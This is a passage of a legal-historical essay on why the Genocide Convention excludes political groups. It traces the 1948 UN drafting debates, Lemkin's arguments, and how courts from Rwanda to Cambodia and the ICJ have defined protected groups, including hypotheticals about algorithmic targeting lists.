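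The two explanations overlap but concern different countries. Abdoh's warning about ratification applied to any government that wanted to be free to suppress unrest, whatever its ideology. Unanimity in the Committee depended above all on the Soviet Union and its allies, which were threatening to withhold their votes. The Americans probably considered both. Neither explanation suggests that they had changed their minds about whether political groups deserved protection.

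The concession did not immediately win over the Soviet Union. Gross said he had been surprised when the Soviet Union and certain other states abstained at the 128th meeting. The English text of the record leaves some doubt about which vote he meant, but the French text refers to the vote on political groups. When the Committee approved the whole draft, by 30 votes with 8 abstentions, the Soviet Union and Poland again abstained, but neither delegate gave political groups as a reason. Platon Morozov, the Soviet delegate, said that the draft left out points his government wanted. Poland's Litauer complained that it did not cover the destruction of a nation's art and culture or prohibit hostile propaganda.

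Gross objected more to the Soviet delegation's plan, announced by Morozov, to propose amendments in the full Assembly. He called this an attempt to frustrate the Committee's work, since the American view was that requests to reconsider a decision belonged in the Committee. Morozov replied that the amendments would only improve the text. The Assembly rejected them, but the Soviet Union still voted for the Convention. *U.N. General Assembly Approves International Convention Outlawing Genocide*, a JTA report from December 1948, gives the vote as 55 in favour with three states absent, and adds that Morozov thought the treaty inadequate and full of loopholes.

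The United States agreed to leave out political groups partly to make the Convention easier for other countries to join, and it got its unanimous vote. The Soviet Union ratified the Convention in 1954, but the United States did not do so until 1988.

Once the drafters had excluded political groups, a government that exterminated its opponents in peacetime committed neither genocide nor, under the Nuremberg definition, a crime against humanity. The Secretariat had pointed out the limits of that definition to the Ad Hoc Committee in the spring.

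Abdoh had proposed that the UN deal with such disagreements by adopting a convention on the points where governments could agree and settling the rest in an additional one, as the International Labour Organization had done over the years with rules on industry and trade. Governments never negotiated an additional convention on political groups. The treaty on crimes against humanity that they are now discussing is the closest thing to one.

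### How far was the Soviet Union responsible?

A common account blames the Soviet Union for the omission. Drawing on extensive archival research, the historian Anton Weiss-Wendt argues in *The Soviet Union and the Gutting of the UN Genocide Convention* (2017) that the Kremlin saw the treaty as a political document and feared its repercussions. Above all, he argues, it wanted to keep its subjugation of Eastern Europe and its vast system of forced labour camps out of any discussion of genocide. This motive is plausible, since Stalin's police had shot more than 600,000 people in 1937 and 1938, many of them as supposed political enemies.

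The Soviet Union and its allies wanted political groups left out, but the communist governments held only six of the 58 seats and could not win a vote unless other delegations agreed with them. They opposed including political groups in October and lost. They also lost when they tried to extend the treaty to cultural genocide, by 25 votes to 16 in the Committee and 31 to 14 in the Assembly.

The vote on 29 November is the best evidence against the idea that the Soviet Union acted alone. If the French text of the record is right, the Soviet Union abstained. Even if all five other communist governments voted for removal, at least 17 of the 22 votes for it came from non-communist governments. Iran and Uruguay are the most likely sources of some of these votes, because their delegates had argued against including political groups in October. The New Zealand report attributes the omission to a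 division of opinion in the Committee and doesn't single out any country.

Some remarks from the debates can also mislead when quoted out of context. In October Morozov said that genocide "was not a political crime", in a speech that comes just before the United Nations' *Seventy-Second Meeting* (1948) in the official records. He was describing the nature of the offence, not excluding people killed for their politics from its victims. He was arguing about whether the definition should include the word "deliberate", and he went on to call genocide a crime in the broadest sense.

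Western governments were just as anxious to protect their freedom of action. When the Allies wrote the Nuremberg charter in 1945, the American prosecutor Robert Jackson wanted crimes against humanity tied to the war because there were "regrettable circumstances" in his own country in which minorities were unfairly treated, and because governments did not ordinarily interfere in how others treated their citizens. In December 1948 Gross said that his government would seriously object if the Convention allowed a state to be sued over injuries to its own people. The United States, Britain and France all opposed the ban on cultural genocide, which the Soviet bloc supported. Delegations on both sides tended to resist the parts of the treaty that might be used against them.

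Weiss-Wendt attributes the Convention's weakness to the political aims of both superpowers, and describes the worries of the American Bar Association and the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations alongside those of the Kremlin. Drumbl's *Book Review* (2018) of his book describes a compromise among states that often acted out of "Cold War selfishness, spite, manipulation, and machination", and presents the final list of protected groups as one result of that compromise.

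The Soviet Union still had more influence than its votes gave it, because the United States wanted a treaty that the Soviet bloc would support. Gross's surprise at the abstention suggests that the Americans had expected leaving out political groups to satisfy Moscow. But if only the Soviet bloc had objected, the United States could have accepted half a dozen abstentions and kept them in. It told the Committee that many states would find a treaty that covered political groups unacceptable, and the speeches from Iran and Latin America gave it good reason to think so.

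## What was Lemkin's objection, and does it hold up?

Lemkin objected to including political groups in the Genocide Convention. In 1947 he told the UN Secretariat that they lack the permanence of nations, races and religions, and that including a category that divided governments could cause the whole treaty to fail. The argument from permanence is weak because it does not distinguish parties from churches or justify limiting a law against mass killing to lasting groups. His worry about ratification was well founded, but it is a better argument for protecting political groups in a separate treaty than for leaving them unprotected.

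Popular accounts sometimes reverse Lemkin's position. According to Facing History & Ourselves' *Raphael Lemkin and the Genocide Convention*, an educational article, the Convention fell short of his ideas because it failed to protect political groups "as he had recommended". The mistake is easy to make because Lemkin prepared the draft of the 1946 resolution on genocide, as Schabas recounts, and the version that the General Assembly adopted names political groups among the victims. Gavira Díaz (2022), in *The Physical, Biological and Cultural Dimensions of Genocide*, traces much of the resolution to Lemkin's writings. But he also quotes a memorandum in which Lemkin asked for clauses against genocide in the postwar peace treaties and wrote of the destruction of "a nation, race or religious group". Delegates amended the resolution before passing it, so the reference to political groups may not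 have come from Lemkin.

### What the three experts thought

Lemkin's reasons appear in the commentary that the Secretariat published with its draft treaty in June 1947, the United Nations' *Draft Convention on the Crime of Genocide* (1947). The Secretariat summarised its experts' opinions there, and Lemkin's opinion on political groups takes up only a few lines. The argument from permanence runs like this:

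1. The Convention should protect groups that last and have a distinct character of their own.
2. National, racial and religious groups are of this kind, but political groups are not.
3. The Convention should therefore leave political groups out.

The argument from ratification is about governments:

1. The Convention concerns the whole world and will fail if too many governments reject it.
2. Governments are deeply divided over political groups.
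3. Including political groups would therefore put the protection of every other group at risk.

These arguments have different consequences for the victims. If political groups are excluded because they lack permanence, a government that wipes out its opponents commits some other crime, and the Convention is complete without them. If they are excluded only to secure ratification, the exclusion is a concession, and the UN still owes them protection elsewhere.

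Henri Donnedieu de Vabres disagreed with Lemkin. He held that genocide was odious whichever group suffered it, and that people might take the exclusion of political groups as justification for destroying them. Vespasian Pella thought the General Assembly should decide the question. Donnedieu de Vabres never attended the experts' meetings, according to the memoirs of John Humphrey, the UN official in charge of the draft, and a member of the French delegation took his place. His opinion matched his government's, and it prevailed in the Secretariat's draft.

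Donnedieu de Vabres had reason to worry about what governments would read into the exclusion of political groups. In 1948 El Salvador's delegate told the Sixth Committee that if a government destroyed a rebellious group, it would do so because of the group's activities and not its political views. A government could make that claim about almost any opposition movement it destroyed.

### Genocide as an attack on nations

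Lemkin's doubts about political groups fit the theory he had set out in his 1944 book *Axis Rule in Occupied Europe*. He built the word "genocide" from the Greek *genos*, a tribe, nation or race, and the Latin *caedere*, to kill. The book describes genocide as a coordinated plan to destroy the foundations of a national group's life. He argued that Germany was doing this in eight fields, with measures that affected food rations, birth rates, religion and schooling.

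Politics is one of the eight fields only in the sense that an occupier can attack a nation through its politics. The Germans abolished self-government in the countries they occupied and attacked the educated classes, who supplied national leaders and organised resistance. Under this theory, a German officer who shot a Polish party leader to deprive Poland of leadership would have been taking part in genocide. A Polish government that shot the same man to stay in power would not have been, because it had no wish to destroy the Polish nation.

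Lemkin explained in *Axis Rule* why nations mattered so much to him. He argued that the world has only as much culture as its nations create, so destroying a nation deprives everyone else of its future contributions (quoted in Abtahi, 2021, *Adjudicating attacks targeting culture*). In the same book, he proposed amending the Hague Regulations, the 1907 rules on land warfare and occupation, to forbid attacks on people "because they belong to a national, religious, or racial group". His list omitted political groups three years before the UN asked for his advice.

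Lemkin's earlier ideas had been broader. For a 1933 conference of criminal lawyers in Madrid, he proposed an international crime of "barbarity", which, as he later described it, included exterminating "social collectivities". That phrase could cover a class or a political movement as well as a people.

Moses (2022), in *Fit for Purpose?*, a critical history of the concept of genocide, traces Lemkin's emphasis on nations to his youth. In the 1920s Lemkin wrote for the Polish-Jewish press in support of a Jewish state in Palestine, and he shared the hope of many Central European thinkers that small nations would each have a state of their own. Moses thinks this outlook made him overlook other ways of killing civilians. Lawyers between the wars were debating air raids and blockades, but Lemkin took little interest. If Moses is right, political groups were one of several kinds of victim that Lemkin's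 theory left out. This does not fully explain their omission, since Lemkin had included social groups in 1933, when he already held these views about nations.

### Should permanence matter?

Governments that made the permanence argument in 1948 mostly meant that people choose to join political groups. *Study of the Question of the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (Ruhashyankiko, 1973), a progress report for the UN, records their opponents' reply that a shared ideal holds religious groups together too.

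The reply is a good one whether "permanent" describes membership or the group itself. People can leave a church as well as a party, and some political organisations are older than religions that the law protects. The Bahá'í faith, for example, dates from the mid-nineteenth century and is younger than the Democratic Party in the United States. Benjamin Whitaker, a British expert who reviewed the Convention for the United Nations (1985), counted Iran's killing of Bahá'ís among his examples of genocide.

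People also do not always choose their political identity. North Korea has long ranked families by what their ancestors did during Japanese rule and the Korean War. After the killings of 1965 and 1966, Indonesian officials kept the relatives of suspected communists out of public jobs for decades. Governments that rely on databases can impose a political identity with even less effort. Even if the striking teacher in Myanmar had ended his strike, he could not have removed his name from a government register.

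Even if political membership were a free choice, that would be a weak reason to leave political groups out of the Convention. Iran's delegate thought that destroying a racial group was "more heinous" because chance alone had brought its members together, a view that Moses thinks echoes Lemkin's. Many people share the intuition that it is especially unjust to kill someone for a trait they cannot help. But the Convention does not apply this intuition consistently, because it protects a Catholic who could save herself by converting. Presumably it does so because nobody should have to give up a faith to stay alive. A socialist should not have to give up her opinions to stay alive either.

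Brazil's delegate relied on a different idea of permanence, arguing that political hatred passes too quickly to lead to genocide because enemies soon become friends. But hatred does not have to last long to lead to genocide. The killers in Rwanda murdered most of their victims in about a hundred days, and the massacres in Indonesia took only months.

Lemkin's theory of culture gives him a better defence than any the delegates offered. A language can die with its speakers, and then nobody can write its poetry, but socialism or liberalism would survive the murder of every socialist or liberal in one country. On this view, killing a party's members and killing a nation are both mass murder, but killing a nation is also an irreplaceable loss to humanity.

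Religious groups are again a problem for this theory. Catholicism would survive the murder of every Catholic in one country, yet the Convention would treat an attempt to destroy that country's Catholics as genocide. The theory also fits poorly with the drafters' rejection of cultural genocide. Under the Convention, a government can suppress a language without committing genocide, so it is hard to justify excluding political groups on the ground that they carry less culture.

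Resolution 96(I) condemns genocide as a denial of a group's right to exist and treats cultural losses as a consequence. That right does not depend on culture, and it applies to a political movement as well as a nation. Donnedieu de Vabres's position was closer to this part of the resolution than Lemkin's was.

These objections leave one difficulty unresolved. A court that has to decide whether somebody intended to destroy a group "in whole or in part" must know what the whole is. A party with membership cards has a clear boundary, but "opponents of the government" may not, and Ruhashyankiko records the fear that protecting political groups would lead to claims for economic and professional groups too. Supporters of protecting political groups answered that the Nazis had identified their political victims without trouble, but this shows only that killers can make a list, not that a judge can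 define the group without relying on it. The difficulty justifies defining political groups carefully, but not excluding a party whose members everyone can identify.

The permanence argument still influenced the law. In 1998 the international tribunal for Rwanda treated "stable and permanent" membership as the common feature of the groups the Convention protects.

### Did leaving political groups out win ratifications?

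Lemkin had good evidence that including political groups would lose the treaty support. The World Jewish Congress, which also wanted to remove them, warned the UN in July 1947 that governments would never admit that this was the main reason they were reluctant, and would delay instead. Several governments did admit it openly. Venezuela's delegate told the Sixth Committee that states would fear having to answer before an international tribunal, even on unfounded charges, and that subversives might use the Convention against them. The Dominican Republic and Egypt agreed that including political groups would draw the UN into every country's domestic struggles.

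Leaving out political groups did not bring quick ratification from the most powerful states. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all put off joining for years or decades, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *The Genocide Convention and its discontents*. The states that had opposed including political groups are a fairer test of Lemkin's prediction, since the omission was meant to satisfy them.

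| State | Position on political groups in 1948 | Year it joined |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Against including them | 1952 |
| Egypt | Against | 1952 |
| Soviet Union | Against | 1954 |
| Iran | Against | 1956 |
| Venezuela | Against | 1960 |
| Dominican Republic | Against | Signed in 1948 but has not ratified |
| Britain | For, but disliked the whole treaty | 1970 |
| United States | For, then asked for their removal | 1988 |

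Brazil and Egypt joined within four years, so omitting political groups may have helped there, but it was not enough for the Dominican Republic. The dates can't show what these governments would have done if the text had covered political groups, and some of them might never have joined. We can conclude at most that the omission removed one obstacle among several.

Other obstacles mattered more than political groups in London and Washington. An internal British memorandum from January 1948, which Moses quotes, warned that critics could accuse Britain of genocide against Germans in its occupation zone, Jews in Palestine and "perhaps certain colonial peoples". The Convention would protect all of these groups even if it left out political ones. The US Senate was still considering the treaty in 1985. According to the Congressional Research Service (1985), the Foreign Relations Committee accepted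 extra conditions that May by 9 votes to 8. One was that no dispute involving the United States could go to the International Court of Justice without specific US consent. Political groups had been out of the text for 37 years by then, but the senators were still worried about foreign judges and their own Constitution.

Leaving political groups out also made the Convention weaker for the groups that Lemkin most wanted to protect. Ecuador and Bolivia warned in 1948 that a government could destroy a racial or religious group on the pretext of its political opinions and escape international punishment. The Dutch jurist Pieter Drost later called this "a wide and dangerous loop-hole". Lemkin argued that the omission might persuade more states to ratify, but that argument leaves out the cases that a wider definition would have made easier to prove.

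The loophole is real, but smaller than some critics expected. Moses predicted in 2022 that Myanmar would probably succeed in passing off its expulsion of the Rohingya as a security measure. The International Court of Justice ruled against Myanmar, but with six dissents, so such a defence can still come close to succeeding.

UN experts continued to disagree about ratification for decades. Ruhashyankiko advised in 1973 against adding political groups to any new treaty on genocide, because some states would then refuse to join. He believed that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protected political groups effectively. Whitaker proposed in 1985 that governments that could not agree might cover these groups in an optional protocol, an extra treaty that parties to the Convention could choose whether to join. This largely answers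 Lemkin's worry, since a government that rejected the protocol could still remain in the Convention, but the governments most likely to destroy their opponents would probably not join the protocol.

### Principle or tactics?

Lemkin's private lobbying looks tactical. In July 1948 he told US State Department officials that Latin American countries had many revolutions and that the winners exterminated opposing groups. He said their governments did not want to admit this in public and might vote against the Convention or try to block it. Moses found the American record of the conversation and reads it as a case for dropping political groups out of expediency. Four months later the United States asked the Committee to remove political groups for much the same reason, although nothing in the record proves that Lemkin persuaded it.

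Lemkin's audience may explain why he argued that way. American diplomats still wanted the Convention to cover political groups, partly to expose Soviet repression. He had little to gain by telling them that communist or anti-communist parties were not the right kind of group. Whatever else he believed, a warning about lost votes was more likely to persuade them.

The historians differ partly because they disagree about what Lemkin meant by a nation. Moses finds an ethnic and partly biological idea of the nation in Lemkin's work, which makes the argument from permanence look sincere. Douglas Irvin-Erickson, in his 2017 biography *Raphaël Lemkin and the Concept of Genocide*, emphasises that Lemkin thought of nations as "families of mind", communities of shared culture rather than blood. If people can join and leave such a nation, it differs much less from a political movement, and Lemkin's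 objection is more likely to have been tactical.

Schabas is more interested in what Lemkin wanted from the law. Henry King, a former Nuremberg prosecutor, remembered meeting Lemkin after the 1946 judgment and finding him upset that the court had not punished genocide committed in peacetime. Schabas suggests that convictions for the racist laws of 1935 and the pogrom of November 1938 would probably have satisfied him. Both targeted Jews, and although the regime had also imprisoned thousands of communists and social democrats before the war, Lemkin did not mention them in his complaint as King recalled it. Schabas also warns against treating Lemkin's opinions as the meaning of the treaty, since governments wrote it and were not bound by his views.

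Lemkin's later conduct suggests that he cared most about protecting the Convention. When the UN was drafting its covenant on civil and political rights in the early 1950s, he feared that the article on the right to life would "swallow up" the ban on genocide, as the Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported. He argued that the article could apply to mass murder as well as to single killings, and that two UN texts on the same subject would nullify the Convention, so he asked for a change of wording. Engelsberg Ideas describes him more broadly as an opponent of the Universal Declaration and the human rights treaties that followed. The covenant eventually addressed his concern with a clause stating that nothing in the article releases a state from its duties under the Genocide Convention.

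This fear weakens the defense of Lemkin that political groups belonged in human rights law. Governments had used that argument in 1948, and Ruhashyankiko repeated it. But Lemkin wanted the covenant's article on life not to cover mass murder. A government's slaughter of its opponents is mass murder, so if he had won on both points, neither text would have dealt with it directly.

In *Hostage of Politics* (2005), Weiss-Wendt argues that Lemkin became entangled in the Cold War and adapted his idea of genocide to the campaign against the Soviet Union, in which East European émigrés were his allies. The charge is fair about his alliances, but it doesn't show that he invented his objection to political groups for tactical reasons. He had already left them off his list in 1944, before the treaty or the Cold War existed. Most likely, he never thought of a party as the kind of group genocide destroys,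 and the need for votes made him press the point.

His treatment of Stalin's crimes supports this. In a 1953 speech in New York, Lemkin described Soviet policy in Ukraine as genocide, including the famine that killed millions of peasants. He argued that the Soviet government had set out to destroy the Ukrainian nation by attacking its intellectuals, church and farmers. Moscow had called many of the victims class enemies and counter-revolutionaries, but Lemkin did not argue that the law should protect people under those labels.

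## Can the Convention's four groups be read to cover political opponents?

Lawyers who want to call the killing of political opponents genocide still argue much as Lemkin did about Ukraine. Because the Convention does not protect political parties or movements, they have to show that the killers were trying to destroy one of the four protected groups. Courts have been open to this argument when the victims led an ethnic minority or defended an occupied nation, but have seldom accepted it when a government killed its own citizens for their opinions.

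### How courts recognise a protected group

The Convention names four kinds of group but does not define them, so the first international court to convict anyone of genocide had to write its own definitions. That court was the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda (ICTR), a UN court, which convicted Jean-Paul Akayesu, the mayor of a rural commune, Taba, in September 1998. According to Crimes of War, a website on the laws of war, the judges held that an ethnic group shares a language or culture, a religious group shares a faith or form of worship, a national group shares citizenship, and a racial group shares inherited physical traits often associated with a region.

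In the ICTR's *Akayesu Judgment*, the definition of an ethnic group did not fit the Tutsi, the main victims of the Rwandan genocide, because they shared a language and much of their culture with the Hutu majority. The judges relied instead on how Rwandans classified one another. Identity cards, a legacy of Belgian colonial rule, recorded each person as Hutu, Tutsi or Twa. Children took their father's identity, and witnesses could say without hesitation which group they belonged to. The judges added that the Convention's drafters had meant to protect "any stable and permanent group", even one outside the four listed kinds.

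No international court has read the list more generously than the Rwanda tribunal did in *Akayesu*, but its judges still excluded political groups. They contrasted groups that people enter by birth with "mobile" groups that people choose to join, such as political and economic groups. Their reasoning resembles Lemkin's argument from permanence and has the same weaknesses. It might still help people born into a political status, such as the North Korean families whom the state ranks by their ancestors' conduct. In 2014, a UN commission of inquiry on North Korea expressed sympathy for a wider definition of genocide, but it did not pursue the idea because it had already found crimes against humanity.

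Later judges did not add a fifth category, and in 2001 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) held that the Convention covers only the four kinds of group it lists. But judges increasingly used the attackers' perceptions to decide whether a group was of one of those kinds. In its 2004 *Brđanin* judgment, the ICTY accepted that the perpetrators' stigmatisation of a group can help to identify it. This is reasonable because races have no clear biological boundaries and killers act on their own ideas about who belongs to one. The same judges warned that perception alone may not be enough, since the killers must harm actual members of the group. The legal scholar Guglielmo Verdirame counted the tribunals' differing approaches to the four groups among the unresolved problems of genocide law.

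Prosecutors also tried to define a group by what its members were not. Milomir Stakić was the leading official in Prijedor, a Bosnian district where Serb forces killed and expelled Muslims and Croats in 1992. Prosecutors wanted the judges to treat all "non-Serbs" there as one targeted group, but the trial judges considered Muslims and Croats separately. According to IRMCT's *Targeted / protected group*, a case-law database kept by the successor to the two UN tribunals, the appeal judges agreed in 2006 that a group must be defined positively, by what its members have in common. They reasoned that somebody who attacks people for lacking a particular ethnicity does not aim to destroy any particular group. One of the appeal judges, Mohamed Shahabuddeen, sided with the prosecution on this point in a separate opinion published by the ICTY.

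The International Court of Justice (ICJ) took the majority's view in *Bosnia v. Serbia* in 2007. It held that genocide depends on "who those people are, not who they are not". It also found support in the drafting history, because delegates had considered the distinguishing characteristics of groups when deciding which to include and which, such as political groups, to exclude. Under this reasoning, many of the labels that governments give their opponents might not define a protected group even if the Convention covered political groups. "Disloyal" and "unreliable" describe people by what they lack, and a list of the disloyal may include liberals, monarchists and people who have only complained about a public service.

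The Rohingya ruling mostly restated settled positions on the definition, Marko Milanovic writes in EJIL: Talk!'s *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026). The contents list of the ICJ's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) shows that the difficulty lay in genocidal intent, which the judges discussed for 96 paragraphs, compared with three on whether the Rohingya were a protected group.

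### Opponents as part of the nation

Argentina's military government abducted and killed thousands of its opponents between 1976 and 1983. Human rights groups put the number at 30,000. The victims included guerrillas, trade unionists, students and priests, and most were Argentines killed by other Argentines. In November 1998 Spain's Audiencia Nacional, a court that handles major crimes, ruled that Spanish judges could investigate these killings as genocide. The next day it applied the same reasoning to Chile, whose former dictator Augusto Pinochet was then under arrest in London.

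The Spanish judges read "national group" to mean a distinct group within a nation, as well as the nation itself. On their account, the junta had defined such a group by singling out people who did not fit its idea of Argentina, and had then tried to exterminate them. The judges also had a practical reason to prefer this reading, because Spanish law let them try foreigners for genocide committed abroad but did not yet include crimes against humanity. Spain added that offence in 2004, and in 2005 the same court convicted Adolfo Scilingo, a naval officer who had thrown drugged prisoners out of aircraft, of crimes against humanity instead of genocide.

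In 2006 a federal court in La Plata, Argentina, sentenced Miguel Etchecolatz, a former police chief, to life imprisonment. It described his offences as crimes against humanity committed in the context of a genocide, relying partly on the General Assembly's 1946 resolution, which had named political groups. The convictions were for murder, torture and unlawful detention, so the reference to genocide was a historical judgement with no effect on the sentence. Other Argentine courts declined to use the word.

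The argument has some support in the text of Article II. A government can try to destroy "part" of a national group, and nothing in the article requires the killers to be foreigners. But the junta chose its victims for their politics rather than their nationality. Argentines who supported it were usually safe, while its agents hunted foreigners for their political views, often with the help of neighbouring dictatorships. Two exiled Uruguayan politicians were among those murdered in Buenos Aires in 1976.

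The argument also depends on a broad definition of destruction. Its defenders, notably the Argentine sociologist Daniel Feierstein, hold that the junta used terror to remake all of Argentine society. German courts similarly convicted Nikola Jorgić, a Bosnian Serb, of genocide in Bosnia on the view that destroying a group as a social unit was enough. The European Court of Human Rights let the conviction stand in 2007 but, as Schabas recounts in *Genocide and the International Court of Justice*, observed that the ICTY's case law supported a narrower reading. Both sides in the Rohingya case accepted that the attacker must seek the group's physical or biological destruction, according to Opinio Juris' *The Gambia v. Myanmar and the Nature of Genocidal “Intent to Destroy”* (2026). Using terror to make Argentines obedient does not meet that test.

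Another problem with the Spanish reading is that it would make nearly every large political massacre genocide, because it treats killing citizens for their opinions as destroying part of the nation. The drafters' vote to remove political groups would then have had no effect.

### Leaders as a substantial part of the group

Political victims are easier to bring within the Convention when they lead a protected group. This argument grew out of the trial of Radislav Krstić, a Bosnian Serb general whose troops took part in the Srebrenica massacre. His lawyers argued that the victims were too small a part of the Bosnian Muslims. In ICTY's *The Prosecutor v. Radislav Krstic* (2004), the appeal judges required the targeted part of a group to be substantial, as the International Court of Justice would in 2007. About 40,000 Muslims lived in the Srebrenica enclave, less than 3% of those in Bosnia, but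 the judges found this part substantial. They started with its size but also considered how important it was to the whole group and how far the attackers' power reached. They confirmed that the massacre was genocide but reduced Krstić's conviction to aiding and abetting it.

Killing a group's leaders might count as destroying the group if the victims' importance matters as well as their number. A UN commission of experts suggested in 1994 that targeting a group's entire leadership, including its politicians and intellectuals, could amount to genocide. The ICTY accepted the principle but required evidence of the effect on the group. In 2015 its appeal judges overturned a finding that the murder of three Muslim leaders from the enclave of Žepa was genocide. Serb forces had already moved the civilians out, and the judges saw no proof that the loss of these three men threatened the community's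 survival.

The European Court of Human Rights came closer to accepting political opponents as victims of genocide in *Drėlingas v. Lithuania* in 2019. Stanislovas Drėlingas had helped the Soviet security service capture a leader of the Lithuanian partisans, who fought Soviet rule after the Second World War. The Soviet authorities later executed the leader. Lithuania's courts convicted Drėlingas of assisting in genocide, reasoning that the partisans had been vital to the survival of the Lithuanian nation. The European Court upheld the conviction by five votes to two. Four years earlier, it had ruled against a similar Lithuanian conviction by nine votes to eight because the national courts had not properly explained this connection.

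A government could use software that maps who calls whom to find the teachers, clerics and organisers at the centre of a minority's life. A campaign to kill them all might meet the *Krstić* test if the aim was to destroy the minority. The same software, used on the majority population, would identify the people a protest movement depends on. Killing them could wipe out the movement, but the nation would survive, and the killers would not intend to destroy it.

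### When party and ethnicity overlap

Governments often treat a whole ethnic group as supporters of a rebel movement. Guatemala's army did so in the early 1980s, when it destroyed hundreds of Maya villages during its war against left-wing guerrillas. A UN-backed truth commission concluded in 1999 that state agents had committed acts of genocide. It held that the army's motive, defeating the guerrillas, did not rule out an intent to destroy Maya communities as a means of doing so. In May 2013 a Guatemalan court convicted the former dictator Efraín Ríos Montt of genocide against the Ixil Maya. The Constitutional Court annulled the verdict ten days later on procedural grounds, and he died before his retrial ended.

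The UN commission on Darfur considered a similar campaign in 2005 and reached a different result. The Fur, Masalit and Zaghawa shared a religion with the militias that attacked them, and many spoke Arabic, but the commission treated them as protected groups because both sides regarded them as separate peoples. It still found no government policy of genocide, because the evidence suggested that Sudan's leaders wanted to drive people from their homes to defeat a rebellion. In some villages, attackers had killed selected men and left the other inhabitants alive. The evidence of intent could support another view, and in 2010 ICC judges added genocide to the arrest warrant for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir.

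These cases show why "as such" is the hardest obstacle for political victims. Ethnicity and membership are often matters of public record, and a small part of a group can count as substantial. But "as such" depends on why the attacker chose the victims, and a government that kills suspected rebels usually has a political reason, which may be genuine. The UN commission on North Korea faced the same problem with religion. It could not determine whether the state had set out to kill Christians as a group or to suppress organised religion by extreme violence.

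The obstacle is lower than governments tend to suggest, because genocide can also have a political motive. The ICTR's appeal judges held in 2004, in the case of the former minister Eliézer Niyitegeka, that "as such" does not mean "solely". A government that kills members of a minority both because it hates them and because they vote for the opposition can therefore commit genocide. If it would have killed any opposition voter, whatever their group, the killings are not genocide, as with the striking miners.

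Comparisons can help judges tell these situations apart. *International Court of Justice's judgment on Myanmar's genocide of Rohingya people* (deHahn, 2026) reports that, in the Rohingya case, the court noted that soldiers attacked Rohingya homes and left non-Rohingya areas in the same places untouched. The court also found it hard to explain the targeting of children except by their membership of the group. For political victims, a useful comparison is with members of the same minority who support the government. Politics is the likely criterion if those supporters live in safety, but probably not if they are killed with the rest.

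### The line in the Khmer Rouge trials

The trials of the Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, applied this distinction to the victims of a single regime. About 1.7 million people were executed or died of hunger and overwork. Most were ethnic Khmers, like their rulers, and the regime treated many of them as enemies because they had lived in cities, served the previous government or come under suspicion within the party.

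A UN-backed court in Phnom Penh convicted two surviving Khmer Rouge leaders of genocide in 2018, but only for crimes against minorities. It convicted Nuon Chea, the movement's second-in-command, of genocide against the Cham, a Muslim people, and the Vietnamese. It convicted Khieu Samphan, the former head of state, of genocide against the Vietnamese alone. Khieu Samphan lost his appeal in 2022, while Nuon Chea died before the court could hear his.

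The evidence about the Cham shows what an attack on a group as such looks like. Officials banned their worship and language and broke up their villages. Survivors from the village of Trea said guards asked prisoners whether they were Cham or Khmer, and spared those who answered Khmer. Being Khmer did not save people suspected of treason at S-21, the regime's main security prison, where at least 12,000 people died. The court convicted the prison's commander, Kaing Guek Eav, known as Duch, of crimes against humanity and war crimes.

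Some writers had called the killing of Khmers by Khmers "autogenocide", a term that relies on the same idea as the Spanish rulings. UN experts who studied the question in 1999 thought it depended on difficult problems of interpretation and intent, and took no position. The court never convicted anyone on that basis. Martin (2026) explains in *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)* that the legal definition does not require killing on the scale of the Holocaust. Scale alone does not make a massacre genocide either, which is why most of the deaths in Cambodia fall outside the definition.

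The regime also applied an ethnic label to its political enemies. In 1978 it purged the party in eastern Cambodia and killed many thousands of people there, accusing them of having "Khmer bodies with Vietnamese minds". The killers considered them traitors, not members of the Vietnamese minority, and the court's genocide findings did not include these victims.

### Groups that exist only as a risk score

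Suppose that a model estimates how likely each citizen is to oppose the government, and the police kill everyone with a score above 0.8. The people on this list may share no language, faith or organisation, and most do not know that it exists. If an official lowers the threshold to 0.7, the list gains thousands of people who have not changed in any way. The people listed would not count as a protected group under any test that the courts have used, including the broad one in *Akayesu*, because they share neither a stable identity nor one of the four protected characteristics.

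Judges use the attacker's perception to decide whether people form an ethnic, national, racial or religious group, or whether a victim belonged to one, but this does not extend the Convention to political opponents. In the 2001 *Bagilishema* case, the ICTR held that it could treat a victim as a member of a protected group if the killer perceived him as one. A man whom militiamen wrongly took for a Tutsi could therefore be a victim of genocide, because the killers placed him in a group that the Convention already protects. Police who kill the people on the opposition list act on a belief about their victims' politics, which does not place the victims in any of the four groups.

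The same rule matters for software that guesses ethnicity from a face, such as the software in many of St Petersburg's cameras. If a government used such cameras to find and kill members of one ethnic minority, it would also kill some people whom the software had misclassified. Their killers could still be guilty of genocide, and the software's mistakes would be no defence.

Harder cases arise when a political score follows ethnic lines. Suppose a region of one million people includes a minority of 100,000. A model flags 5,000 people as opponents, 4,500 of them from the minority, and the government kills them all. The killings destroy 4.5% of the minority. Srebrenica's Muslims were a smaller share of Bosnia's Muslims, so the small proportion would not by itself defeat a charge of genocide. But the list could have several explanations. The minority may really oppose the government more often.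 The police may have watched it more closely and so trained the model on more of its conduct. Or the designers may have chosen signs of ethnicity, such as the minority's language or visits to its shrines, in order to target the minority.

The killings would be genocide only if they were committed with intent to destroy the minority, and under the ICJ's test that intent must be the only reasonable inference from the evidence. The skewed list alone would not prove it. Investigators would need to find out who chose the inputs and what those people had been told to look for. They would also compare the model's errors with what the police did afterwards. If officers released majority citizens once they discovered a mistake but killed minority citizens anyway, the score was probably a pretext. Written specifications and logs could make intent easier to prove than in Darfur, if the government kept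 them and a court could obtain them.

Rwanda's history suggests one way a government could create a protected group. The words Hutu and Tutsi predate colonial rule, but colonial identity cards helped to fix who was which, and by 1994 Rwandans had lived by those categories for two generations. A state that printed "disloyal" on identity cards, passed the label to children and stopped the two classes from marrying might eventually create what a court would call an ethnic group. That would take decades of segregation, so a list that an AI model can replace every night would not create such a group by itself.

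## Which national laws treat destroying a political group as genocide?

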